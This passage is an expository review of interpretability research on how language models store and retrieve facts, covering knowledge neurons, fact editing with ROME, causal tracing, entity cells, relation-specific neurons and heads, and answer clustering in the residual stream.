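If the method picks out stored facts, it should find nothing, or at least a different pattern, when applied to something that is not a fact. Niu and colleagues tried it on English grammar, again in BERT, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in whether a determiner agrees with its noun, as in "those horses" and "that horses". The method identified the same neuron for every pair with "these" or "those", and another neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of the pairs with "that". Both neurons were in the upper layers, like the knowledge neurons, and the scores were about as concentrated as they are for facts.

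Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of words that the researchers had not used to find it, such as "both" and "several". But it lowered the probability of "scattered" too, which is often but not always followed by a plural noun. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold "token expression patterns", or habits about which words go together, rather than knowledge. Editing the neurons also had little effect in practice, overturning the model's choice between the two forms in at most 5.2% of cases.

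This shows that finding a small set of neurons with this method is not evidence of a special store for facts. Facts could still have their own neurons, since a model could have a few neurons for plurals and a few others for Dublin. "Which words go together" also fairly describes what BERT needs in order to fill the blank after "The capital of Ireland is".

A more direct objection concerns the wording of the question. If a few neurons hold a fact, the same ones should matter however one asks for it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, located neurons separately for each wording in GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. If $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set found for wording $i$, their consistency score is

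$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons in at least two of the sets } \mathcal{N}_i}{\text{number of neurons in any of the sets } \mathcal{N}_i}$$

Suppose three wordings give the sets of neurons {a, b, c}, {c, d, e} and {f, g}. Of the seven neurons, only c appears in more than one set, so the score is 1/7, or about 0.14. The measure is lenient because a neuron counts as consistent even if it matters for only two of nine wordings.

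Chen and colleagues call a fact inconsistent if its score falls below a threshold. In Llama 3 8B, three methods of locating neurons agreed in classing 77% of the facts as inconsistent, with an average score of only 0.03. The share was 42% in GPT-2 and 55% in Llama 2 7B. Even the "consistent" facts in Llama 3 8B had average scores below 0.2. Dai and colleagues could not have seen this in their final sets of neurons, because they discard neurons that matter for only a few wordings, then loosen that requirement if too few neurons are left.

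Low overlap could also come from noisy scores, so the researchers tested for this by erasing neurons. For the inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, erasing the neurons found for one wording scored 0.34 on that wording but only 0.04 on the rephrasings, where a higher score means more effective erasure. For the consistent facts, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons for all wordings at once also worked on the rephrasings of inconsistent facts (0.40), but it raised perplexity on ordinary text by 105%, and the score for leaving unrelated facts unchanged fell from 0.90 to 0.50.

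Chen and colleagues propose "query localisation" instead: each way of asking has its own neurons, and attention determines which of them become active. On this view, the four neurons that Dai and colleagues found for a fact are the ones that its wordings happen to share. The proposal fits the erasure results, but so does the simpler idea that many neurons contribute a little to each answer and that the highest scorers vary from one sentence to the next. (Wordings are only one kind of variation. Asking for the same fact as a multiple-choice question, for instance, changes much more of the input.)

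### Editing a fact

Researchers have often supported a claim about where a fact is stored by changing the model there. Dai and colleagues edited about four knowledge neurons per fact, subtracting the old answer's vector from each neuron's value vector and adding eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became the model's top answer in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons in the same way. Niu and colleagues cite later tests, on other models and facts, in which edits to knowledge neurons succeeded between 2% and 48% of the time.

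ROME, a method from 2022, works much more reliably. It changes the output matrix of one MLP layer so that the vector for the subject produces a new answer. But Niu and colleagues found that the edit often doesn't change other answers that should change with it. After they edited GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit made the model say that someone with a toothache should see a lawyer, it still said that someone with tooth pain should see a dentist.

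The Canada result is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model gathers a country's attributes at the country's name, as in the three-step account of Geva and colleagues, it may store what it has learned about Canada and about Rome in different places, and changing one need not change the other. The toothache result is harder to explain away, because the prompt is a paraphrase of the original.

Does a successful edit at least confirm that the fact was where the researchers edited? Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing: much as Choe and colleagues did, they added noise to the subject and then restored a few MLP layers at a time. The score is the share of the lost probability that returns:

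$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In one example, adding noise reduced the model's probability that the Space Needle is in Seattle from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring five layers raised it to 0.46, the effect would be about 0.5.

ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, because early-to-middle layers have the largest tracing effects on average. For many individual facts, the effect peaked in other layers, such as layers 16 to 20, yet ROME did no worse on these facts. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

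These figures leave room for doubt, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. When nearly every edit works, the tracing effect has little left to predict. But they also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. There the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, leaving more for other factors to explain, and the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

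Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others have added. The experiment examined whole layers rather than neurons, so it doesn't directly test the sets of neurons that Dai and colleagues identified. But it weakens the argument that a successful edit confirms where a fact is stored, including when Dai and colleagues' own edits to BERT are used as evidence.

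### MLP blocks or attention?

An early study of closed-book question answering contradicts the assumption behind all of this work, that MLP blocks are the right place to look. In *A Peek Into the Memory of T5* (2022), Alkhaldi, Chu and Kurohashi studied T5, a model with an encoder that processes the question and a decoder that generates the answer. Using questions from Natural Questions, a set of real web searches, they computed how much each weight matrix would have to change to correct the model's answers. Nearly all the change was in the matrices that produce the attention heads' queries, the vectors that determine which positions a head attends to, and hardly any was in the MLP matrices. Adding random noise to the queries also damaged performance much faster than adding it to the MLP outputs.

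They concluded from this that the MLP blocks do not store factual knowledge, which goes further than the evidence. They themselves attribute the resistance to noise to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. They also averaged the gradients over whole matrices and over all questions. If each fact depends on a few of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and different facts depend on different neurons, this average would hide the neurons Dai and colleagues were looking for.

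Their pruning experiments are more informative. After they removed enough encoder heads to lower accuracy by about 10 points, 53% of the answers shared no words with the model's earlier ones. For example, "Sheryl Crow" became "Elton John". When they removed decoder heads, only 22% of the answers shared no words with the earlier ones, and garbled names were more common, such as "Jason Fle" for "Jason Flemyng". The encoder therefore seems to select the entity, and the decoder to write out its name. The heads that mattered most were largely the same for all three question sets. When they sorted the questions by type of answer, similar types, such as places and geopolitical entities, depended on similar parts of the model. They found this only when they summed importance over each of T5's three kinds of attention; comparing single heads or layers showed no meaningful pattern.

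A recent replication also gives evidence against storage in MLP neurons, at least in one layer. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) studied the last MLP block of GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons, and described 27 of them as a routing circuit. Some of these are active on most ordinary text, while others push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and", suppress unsuitable candidates or respond to the ends of paragraphs. Balogh applied the scoring method of Dai and colleagues to 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of these belonged to the circuit, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Eight of the circuit's neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter".

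Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, and it rose for 17 of the 20 prompts. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons favour common words over the factual answer, which attention has already brought to the final position. McGrath and colleagues similarly found that late MLP blocks often lower the score of the model's top answer.

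The rise is strange, however, because zeroing a single neuron with a positive attribution score must lower the correct answer's probability. Either the ranking included neurons with large negative scores, or the neurons have a different effect when zeroed together. Balogh also took the top 20 neurons for each prompt, whereas Dai and colleagues kept about four that many wordings shared. Keeping only shared neurons is meant to remove those with other functions, but it would also keep any that score highly on nearly every prompt.

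The result is good evidence that neurons with high attribution scores can be unrelated to a particular fact. It provides little evidence about storage elsewhere in GPT-2 small, because most of the recall happens before the last block. Balogh leaves open whether the knowledge neurons in BERT store facts or do something similar to the circuit in GPT-2.

### A lookup spread over five layers

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed attempt to trace a fact through the neurons, examined earlier layers. It studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, recalls whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football, using 1,500 athletes whose sport the model could give correctly. For most names, the model has to recognise the combination of first name and surname, because each part is ambiguous by itself. Knowing that Michael Jordan and Tim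 Duncan play basketball, for example, doesn't tell you which sport a Michael Duncan plays.

The model recalls the sport in three stages. In the first two layers, attention heads combine the parts of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 (counting from 0) then turn the name into a vector from which a simple linear classifier can read the sport. Later, a few heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt. To check this, Google DeepMind's interpretability team replaced parts of the model with simpler versions in a companion post. The classifier, which they built from the weights of one attention head, kept 98% accuracy. Accuracy was still 85% when they removed the context before the name and most of the attention, and stopped after layer 6. Guessing would give about 33%.

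This locates the lookup in five MLP blocks, more than Alkhaldi and colleagues would have predicted. Attempts to narrow it down to individual neurons mostly failed. In another post, Google DeepMind's team started from the simplest hypothesis they could think of that still lets one neuron be used for many athletes: each neuron responds to a certain set of full names and outputs everything the model knows about those people. If so, the same neurons should matter for every fact about one person. The team ablated each neuron in the five layers, one at a time, and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on one fact were almost uncorrelated with the effects on another, except for two facts whose answers were both years. This is also evidence against single neurons that represent Jordan as a whole, sometimes called entity cells, at least in these layers.

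They then asked whether the neurons that pass the sport on are the ones that recognise the name. If $A$ means that the first name is Michael and $B$ that the surname is Jordan, and $E$ is a neuron's average activation, they computed

$$E(A, B) - E(\text{not } A, B) - E(A, \text{not } B) + E(\text{not } A, \text{not } B)$$

This measure is zero for a neuron that adds up evidence from the two names, and positive for one that responds specifically to the combination. Neurons that fed the sport directly to the extracting head accounted for a median of about 23% of the total effect. The rest of the recognition happened in earlier neurons, so the lookup takes several steps.

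The team could not say what the steps are. The idea that the first layers scramble each name into a distinctive code and the later ones look the code up did not fit the results, because a classifier could read the sport better and better from layer to layer, with no point at which scrambling ended and lookup began. The team did find one neuron in layer 5 that was more active on baseball players and distinguished them from other athletes fairly well. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But this neuron is for a sport, not for the fact that a given person plays it, and on Wikipedia text it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links".

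Nanda and colleagues argue that there may be nothing more to find. Knowing one athlete's sport doesn't help predict another's, so the model has to learn something like a large table, and training doesn't favour an arrangement that people can read. They chose athletes partly for this lack of pattern, and facts with more structure could be different. Failing to find readable steps doesn't prove that there are none. Still, their result is stronger evidence than the failed edits that a fact isn't stored in a few neurons, because they first showed which layers do the lookup and then tested the neurons inside them.

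### Other units

Single facts may be easier to isolate in units other than neurons. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with sparse autoencoder latents in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using the same collection of reworded facts as Dai and colleagues. Ablating the most active latents in the residual stream after the MLP blocks cut the correct answer's probability by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times as much as ablating the selected neurons. Ablating a single latent cut it by about 60%. The latents were also easier to describe. When a language model predicted each unit's activations, its predictions correlated with the real ones at about 0.6 for latents, around four times the correlation for neurons.

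The comparison favours the latents because the residual stream contains everything the model has computed so far, including the answer once the model has found it. A latent there could represent "the next word is Paris" without being related to how the model stored the fact. But this can't explain most of the gap, because latents of the MLP activations, which are closer to what the neurons represent, did nearly as well.

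The researchers considered it unreliable to test whether a latent belongs to a single fact, because each fact activates so few latents that two facts could look separate by chance. Instead, they took the latents for five relations and varied the share of questions about those relations from 0% to 100%. The latents were nearly inactive at 0% and became more active as the share rose, while the neurons were active even at 0%. This is good evidence that latents separate relations better than neurons do, but it doesn't show whether any latent separates Dublin as Ireland's capital from Paris as France's. Arora and colleagues, by contrast, needed no more neurons than latents to explain a choice between verb forms. The two studies used different tasks and selected their neurons differently, so the difference in results may partly reflect the selection.

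Nanda and colleagues think latents would not solve the problem that stopped the work on athletes. An autoencoder describes the vectors before and after a lookup, but the question was how the weights turn one into the other. Parameter decomposition addresses that question directly. It splits the weight matrices into simple parts and aims for as few of them as possible to matter for any one input. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a small four-layer language model, but their demonstration edit changed how the model predicts emoticons, not a fact.

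Other researchers build the fact storage themselves instead of searching for it in trained models. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, note that how MLP layers store facts is still unclear, and construct MLP blocks that provably map a given set of keys to the right values. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, calculate the weights of such blocks directly from the facts, without training, and can change a fact without retraining. Because they know the formula for the weights, they know exactly how these blocks store each fact. Only experiments on trained models can show whether training leads a language model to the same arrangement.

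## Do components group questions by entity, by relation or by answer?

Even if no small set of neurons stores a single fact, components could still specialise in groups of facts. "What is the capital of France?" belongs to at least three groups: questions about France, questions about capitals, and questions whose answer is Paris. Researchers have found evidence for all three groupings, but in different parts of the network and mostly in different models.

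### Neurons for entities

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for MLP neurons that respond to one entity whatever the question asks about it. They call these entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. They took 200 popular entities from PopQA, mostly places, people and film titles, and put each into phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump".

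At the last token of the name, they recorded the activation of every neuron and standardised it, so that $z = 3$ means three standard deviations above the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. The stability score of a neuron for an entity is

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{(\text{standard deviation of } z) + \epsilon}$$

where the mean and standard deviation run over the prompts about that entity, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with $z$ values of 8 and 10 scores $9^2/1 = 81$, while one with values of 4 and 14 has the same mean but scores only about 16. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate for that entity.

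The score has a weakness when there are few prompts, and the researchers used only two per entity. A barely active neuron with $z$ values of 1.00 and 1.01 scores about 200, more than either neuron above. Among half a million neurons, some will be this consistent by chance. If the top neurons had scored highest by chance, they should change when the model changes slightly. But after Qwen2.5-7B's instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron.

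In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5 of 28. The two exceptions belonged to the titles "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words.

The score does not compare entities with each other, so a neuron that responds to every country could rank first for Peru. To test for selectivity, Yona and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by a factor lowered from 1 to −3. For Barack Obama's neuron, a factor of −3 reduced the normalised score for recalling facts about him from 1 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed a test of this kind, which required a substantial loss of recall for the matching entity without a general breakdown of the model.

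The researchers take this as evidence that the neurons are necessary, but multiplying a neuron's output by −3 does much more than remove it. If the neuron normally adds $5v$ to the residual stream, it now adds $-15v$, a change four times as large as switching it off. The test shows that these neurons can selectively disrupt the model's recall of an entity, but not that recall would fail without them.

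In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the vector at X to an average over many entities. They then set a single neuron to a value based on its activation for the missing entity. They tested 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was included, and counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's top five predictions. The model recovered 63.3% of the answers with the missing entity's neuron, compared with 1.8% with either another entity's neuron or the average vector alone.

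This is strong evidence that one neuron can point the model towards a particular entity. But the 63.3% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and kept the best. The questions also covered only entities that had passed the forgetting test, and all 200 entities were popular.

The effects were weaker in other model families. In this table, injecting up to five neurons counts as successful if it restores at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly beats the controls.

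| Model | Entities that pass the forgetting test (of 200) | Successful injections among these |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In the four models outside the Qwen family, the top neurons were also generally deeper and more widely spread across the layers. In OLMo, reversing a neuron harmed answers about the control entity too.

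It is also unclear whether the neurons respond to entities or to names. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same neuron ranked first for "FBI" and for the bureau's full name, and another ranked first for "Paris" in several scripts, which suggests that they represent more than spelling. But "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid" also share a neuron, as do "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", and "Japan" and "Empire of Japan". The two names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded the activations at that word. A city and a football club are different entities, so the Madrid neuron seems to respond to the word "Madrid".

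Nanda and colleagues found evidence against an entity cell for Michael Jordan, which also appears to conflict with these results. But they studied Pythia 2.8B, ablated neurons instead of reversing them, and looked only at layers 2 to 6, whereas many of Qwen's entity cells are in layers 0 and 1. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

A second conflict is harder to explain. Choe and colleagues found that early attention blocks, not MLP blocks, accounted for most of the recovery of facts in Qwen models, yet MLP entity cells are clearest in Qwen. Both results could be right if a large change to a neuron's activation can steer the model even though the neuron contributes little in normal use.

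### Neurons for relations

Dai and colleagues had found that the knowledge neurons most common among one relation's facts matter much more for that relation than for others. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for such neurons directly. They studied 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive, a person's mother and the constellation a star belongs to, in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. For each relation, they set aside 50 facts for testing and selected neurons using only the remaining facts that the model answered correctly.

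They averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens of a prompt and used average precision to measure how well this number separated prompts about the relation from prompts about other relations. To calculate average precision, they ranked the prompts from highest to lowest output. At each prompt about the relation, they took the share of relation prompts among those ranked so far, and then averaged these shares. The score is 1 if all the relation prompts rank above the others. If there are two relation prompts and they rank first and third, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83.

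Liu and colleagues kept the top 3,000 neurons per relation, about 0.4% of those they considered in the 7B model. They count the two inputs to each activation $m_j$, and the coordinates of the MLP block's output, as separate neurons. Most of the neurons they kept were in the middle layers.

Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on the held-out facts for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The held-out facts were about different subjects, so the neurons can't simply be specific to the entities used to find them. They could still respond to the wording of the question, since the test prompts followed the same templates. But when the researchers translated the prompts into five languages, zeroing the neurons found in English also lowered accuracy on most relations in the other languages, which is some evidence against that explanation.

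Some relations depend on far more neurons than others. In the 7B model, zeroing 50 neurons reduced accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, whereas accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after the researchers zeroed 50,000. They also tested 103 questions that the model answered correctly with 1,000 neurons zeroed but not with 3,000. When they zeroed only the additional 2,000, the model failed on 25 of these questions. Most of the failures therefore required zeroing both groups, as one would expect if many neurons contribute to each answer or can compensate for each other.

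Zeroing the neurons for one relation often reduced accuracy on other relations too. In both models, zeroing the neurons for a person's sport also reduced accuracy on the person's playing position, but zeroing the position neurons did not have the same effect on sport. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model needs to work out the sport before the position. Other effects are harder to interpret. For example, zeroing the neurons for constellations reduced accuracy on which continent a landmark is in.

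Switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes improved accuracy on another. In the 7B model, accuracy on questions about people's mothers improved with the neurons for 5 of the other 11 relations, each switched off separately. The researchers call this interference and propose that some neurons confuse the model when it answers questions about other relations. But with 50 test questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and each model has 132 pairs of different relations to compare, so some improvements would occur by chance. Switching off the neurons for a landmark's country raised accuracy on questions about its continent in the 7B model but lowered it in the 13B model. The two models showed no consistent pattern in which relations affect which.

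The bigger problem is that a relation usually determines both the type of entity in the question and the type of answer, so a neuron for "chief executive of" might really be a neuron for companies or for people's names. Liu and colleagues tested this by selecting neurons for entity types, using neutral prompts such as "Lincoln has a". In the 13B model, the neurons for chief executives overlapped noticeably with those for companies, and the neurons for company headquarters with those for cities. Part of what looks like grouping by relation is therefore grouping by type of entity or answer. Entity types don't explain all of it, because most of the selected neurons were in a relation set or an entity-type set but not both.

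### Heads for relations

The outputs of attention heads also contain information about the relation. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) recorded what each head added to the residual stream just before the model named the answer. A linear classifier trained on these outputs, with five examples of each of five relations, identified the relation in new sentences about 90% of the time in four Llama and Qwen models, where guessing would give 20%. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the classifier received only what the heads had copied from the end of the entity's name, so much of the information about the relation comes from words other than the name.

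Ablation provides evidence that models use relation-specific heads. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines facts that depend on the year. Changing the relation in the prompt changed which heads attended to the entity, and ablating these heads harmed the correct prediction more than ablating random heads with similar contributions. However, heads that look specific to a relation may be partly general. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) reports that separate searches for the heads behind different relations repeatedly found a shared group, plus smaller sets that varied by relation. That study tested how models respond to distracting context, so the result may not apply to ordinary recall.

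### How "Italy" wins

*Summing Up the Facts* sorts heads into subject, relation and mixed heads, and shows how information about the entity and the relation combines into an answer. Its main experiments tested Pythia 2.8B on 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering 10 relations.

The researchers calculated how much each head adds directly to the score for "Italy", then split this amount by the positions the head reads from. Leaving out a rescaling step,

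$$\text{score}_h(\text{Italy}) = \sum_k a_{h,k}\,(x_k W_h) \cdot u_{\text{Italy}}$$

where $a_{h,k}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $k$, $x_k$ is the vector at that position, $W_h$ is the head's fixed transformation and $u_{\text{Italy}}$ is the model's stored vector for "Italy". Adding up the terms for "The Colosseum" gives the subject's share, and adding up those for "is in the country of" gives the relation's share. If the subject's share is more than ten times the relation's, on average over prompts with the same relation, the researchers call $h$ a subject head. If the relation's share is more than ten times the subject's, it is a relation head. Everything between is mixed.

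When subject heads for country questions read from "Colosseum", they raise the score of "Italy", but also the scores of "Rome" and "Roman". Relation heads raise the scores of many countries regardless of the building, and the MLP blocks at the last position do much the same. Only "Italy" is raised by both the subject heads and these other components, so it gets the highest total. The runners-up fit this explanation, since "Albania", ranked second, is a wrong country, and "Rome", ranked third, is a fact about the Colosseum that answers a different question.

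Mixed heads draw on both the subject and the relation. In a prompt about the Colosseum, head 22 in layer 23 added 1.26 to the score for "Italy" (0.96 from the subject and 0.30 from the relation) and 0.94 to the score for "Rome". But the 0.30 doesn't come from the relation alone, because information about the Colosseum had evidently already spread to the words after it. The relation's share of the head's output raised "Italy" more than any other word. When the researchers stopped the earlier words of the relation from attending to "Colosseum", "Italy" dropped to 16th in that share.

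Across all prompts, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%, not counting components that lowered it. These shares vary by relation. Removing the relation heads' direct contributions increased the loss by 710% for questions about a landmark's country, but by only 11% for questions about the main nutrient in a food. These percentages are rough because there were only about ten prompts per relation.

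The types are also less distinct than their names suggest. One head is important as a relation head for both sports and countries, but its strongest outputs over 10,000 other prompts were mostly words for places and positions, so it may specialise in neither relation. In the larger Pythia 6.9B, a head that attended only to the relation could still pick out basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. It lost this ability when the researchers prevented the relation's words from attending to the name. In larger models, where a head attends may therefore not reliably show whether it depends on the entity.

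### Questions with the same answer

If the contributions add up to one answer, different questions with that answer should end in similar internal states. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) tested when this happens, using 2,256 facts with 62 different answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. For example, "Argentina" could answer a question about a person's citizenship, a town's location or a film's origin. Rana asked four models these questions and recorded the residual stream at the last position of the prompt after every layer.

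For each answer $a$ and layer, he computed a centroid, the average state of the questions that the model answered with $a$, whether or not the answer was right:

$$c_a = \frac{1}{|Q_a|} \sum_{q \in Q_a} h_q$$

Here $Q_a$ is the set of those questions and $h_q$ is the state for question $q$. He then took questions about other people, towns and films, and measured how often the nearest centroid was the one for the model's answer. Before measuring distances, he rescaled the states because a few very large coordinates would otherwise dominate.

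In Llama-3.1-8B, this share jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, then rose to 94%. The share also jumped at a single layer in each of the other three models, between 62% and 71% of the way through the network. It was 6% to 8% with randomly reassigned answers and 11% to 18% with the spelling of the question alone. The jump was much smaller for sports than for countries, cities and languages.

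Questions with the same answer tend to be grouped together even when their relations differ. When Rana built Llama-3.1-8B's centroids from only one relation, such as citizenship, they still identified 91% of the answers to questions with other relations. Some similarity is inevitable near the output, because all these questions must produce the same word. But the share stayed at 94% after he removed from every state the directions that the model uses to write the answers' names. He notes that the states might still represent the output word "Argentina" in some other form, rather than anything about the country.

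To find out whether the model uses this grouping, Rana took questions that it had answered wrongly and shifted the state from the wrong answer's centroid to the right one's:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

Applied 90% of the way through the network, the shift produced the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, compared with 2% to 4% for a random shift of the same size. These late shifts were nearly half as long as the state, so they may have put the answer almost directly into the output. The contrast with earlier layers is more informative. Before the jump, shifts corrected at most 1% of the wrong answers, while shifts of a similar size just after it corrected 4% to 16%.

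Rana's result is good evidence that models group questions by answer in their later layers. It is weaker evidence for specialised components, because Rana measured the whole residual stream. A centroid for Argentina does not imply that any head or neuron responds only to Argentina. The general-purpose heads in the Colosseum example could produce the same cluster if their outputs added up to a similar vector for every question with that answer.

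### Early entities, late answers

Together, these results suggest a sequence close to the three-step account of Geva and colleagues: first the entity, then the relation, then the answer.

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) tested the order in which the relation and the entity begin to determine the output in four models, by copying the state at the last position from one prompt into another. Suppose the state from a prompt about the language of Japan is copied into a prompt about the capital of France. In middle layers, the answer was usually "French", so the copied state changed the relation but not the country. In late layers, it was usually "Japanese", so the copied state changed both. The relation began to determine the output 10 to 16 layers before the entity did. Yet copying the vector at the entity's name worked in 90% to 100% of cases in early layers, so information about the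 entity was available long before it reached the last position.

The late stage could equally represent the answer. A state that makes the model output "Japanese" might contain "Japan" plus the relation, or it might contain the finished answer. Agarwal's experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, but Rana's results favour the second.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) measured the early stage by freezing the vector at the name after a given layer and passing it unchanged to all later layers. They looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. Three of these studies use versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, which makes a rough timeline possible.

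| Layer | Event | Study |
|---|---|---|
| about 5 (average) | The name's vector needs no further processing | Hochman and colleagues |
| 10 | The relation controls the output from the last position | Agarwal |
| 15 | The state at the last position clusters by answer | Rana |
| 20 | Copying the last position's state transfers the specific answer | Agarwal |

The order fits the sequence, although the studies used different prompts and thresholds. But Llama-3.1-8B is also one of the models in which injecting entity cells rarely worked, succeeding for only 5 of 40 candidates. A model can apparently process the entity early without representing it in a single neuron.

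Hochman and colleagues also found that this early processing took several layers on average, and that about 80% of the facts had an alternative route through other, usually deeper, layers. To test whether the model first forms a recognisable identity for the entity, they inserted the vectors into another prompt and checked whether the model could name the entity. This worked at some point along the main route for only 13% of facts in Llama and 9% in Qwen3 8B. The test could miss identities stored in another form, but its results do not support the idea that a model must identify the entity before retrieving facts about it.

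The relation neurons are the hardest to place in the sequence. They are mostly in the middle layers, as one might expect, but Liu and colleagues averaged activations over the whole prompt. This average can't distinguish a neuron that responds to the word "capital" where it occurs from one that prepares the name of a capital city at the last position. Comparison is also difficult because none of the other studies discussed here examined Llama 2.

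Qwen2.5-7B is the best candidate for a complete test. Its entity cells are in the first six layers and survive instruction tuning, and Rana found that the instruction-tuned version clusters questions by answer from layer 20. A researcher could switch off the entity cell for a town and see whether the hidden state still reaches the centroid of the right country. If it does, the cell is one possible way to access the entity, but the model does not depend on it.

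## Are there neurons for subject areas such as biology or law?

Models seem to have neurons that matter more for one subject area than for others, but there is little good evidence of neurons that matter for only one. A subject area is a larger and looser group than a relation. Questions about capital cities share a relation, a type of entity and a type of answer, whereas one biology question may be about enzymes and the next about finches. A neuron for biology would have to respond to something such questions have in common. Neurons specialise much more clearly in particular languages or in programming code.

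*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) reports that zeroing the 1% of neurons most active on medical text cut performance on medical questions by 20%, and that zeroing 5% cut it by 62.6%. This result alone does not show that the neurons are specific to medicine, because many of them are probably highly active on any text. Zeroing them might reduce performance on history questions just as much.

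### Neurons for exam questions

In *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025) make the best-known case that such neurons exist. They gave Llama 2 7B 552 MMLU questions from six high-school subject areas: biology, physics, chemistry, mathematics, computer science and geography. The model answered with only an option letter. They used three prompt templates per question and shuffled the options, so that a neuron for the letter "B" would not look like a neuron for the topic.

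They scored neurons by integrated gradients, as Dai and colleagues had, and kept those with at least 20% of the highest score for the question. Some neurons still turned up for question after question, so the researchers multiplied each neuron's score by a discount:

$$\mathrm{ica}(n) = \log \frac{|C|}{|\{c \in C : n \in c\}| + 1}$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of questions, and the denominator is the number of questions for which neuron $n$ was kept, plus one. With 552 questions, the score of a neuron kept for 5 of them is multiplied by about 4.5, and the score of one kept for 150 by about 1.3. The researchers also removed any neuron kept for more than 30% of the questions, after which about 13 neurons per question remained.

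The discount makes the method favour neurons for individual questions over the subject-area neurons of interest here. A neuron that matters for all 100 biology questions and no others gets a factor of $\log(552/101)$, or about 1.7, while a neuron that matters for only one question gets 5.6.

The ablation test has a similar limitation. The researchers doubled or zeroed the neurons found for a question and compared the change in the probability of its correct answer with the change on random questions from unrelated fields. The change was 4.4 times as large on the original question with doubling and 5.6 times as large with zeroing. With the method of Dai and colleagues, adapted to multiple choice, the ratio was 1.0, meaning no selectivity. So the discount helps find selective neurons, but they could be selective for one question about enzymes rather than for biology. Telling these apart would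 require ablating the neurons found for some biology questions and testing the model on other biology questions.

When Chen and colleagues pooled the neurons for each subject area, any two areas shared 35% to 49% of their neurons, even though the researchers had already removed the most common ones. Biology and geography shared the most. The same method applied to questions in six languages gave overlaps of only 2% to 13% between languages. The questions in each language covered the same five relations, such as place of birth and employer, so differences in subject matter are unlikely to explain the low overlap.

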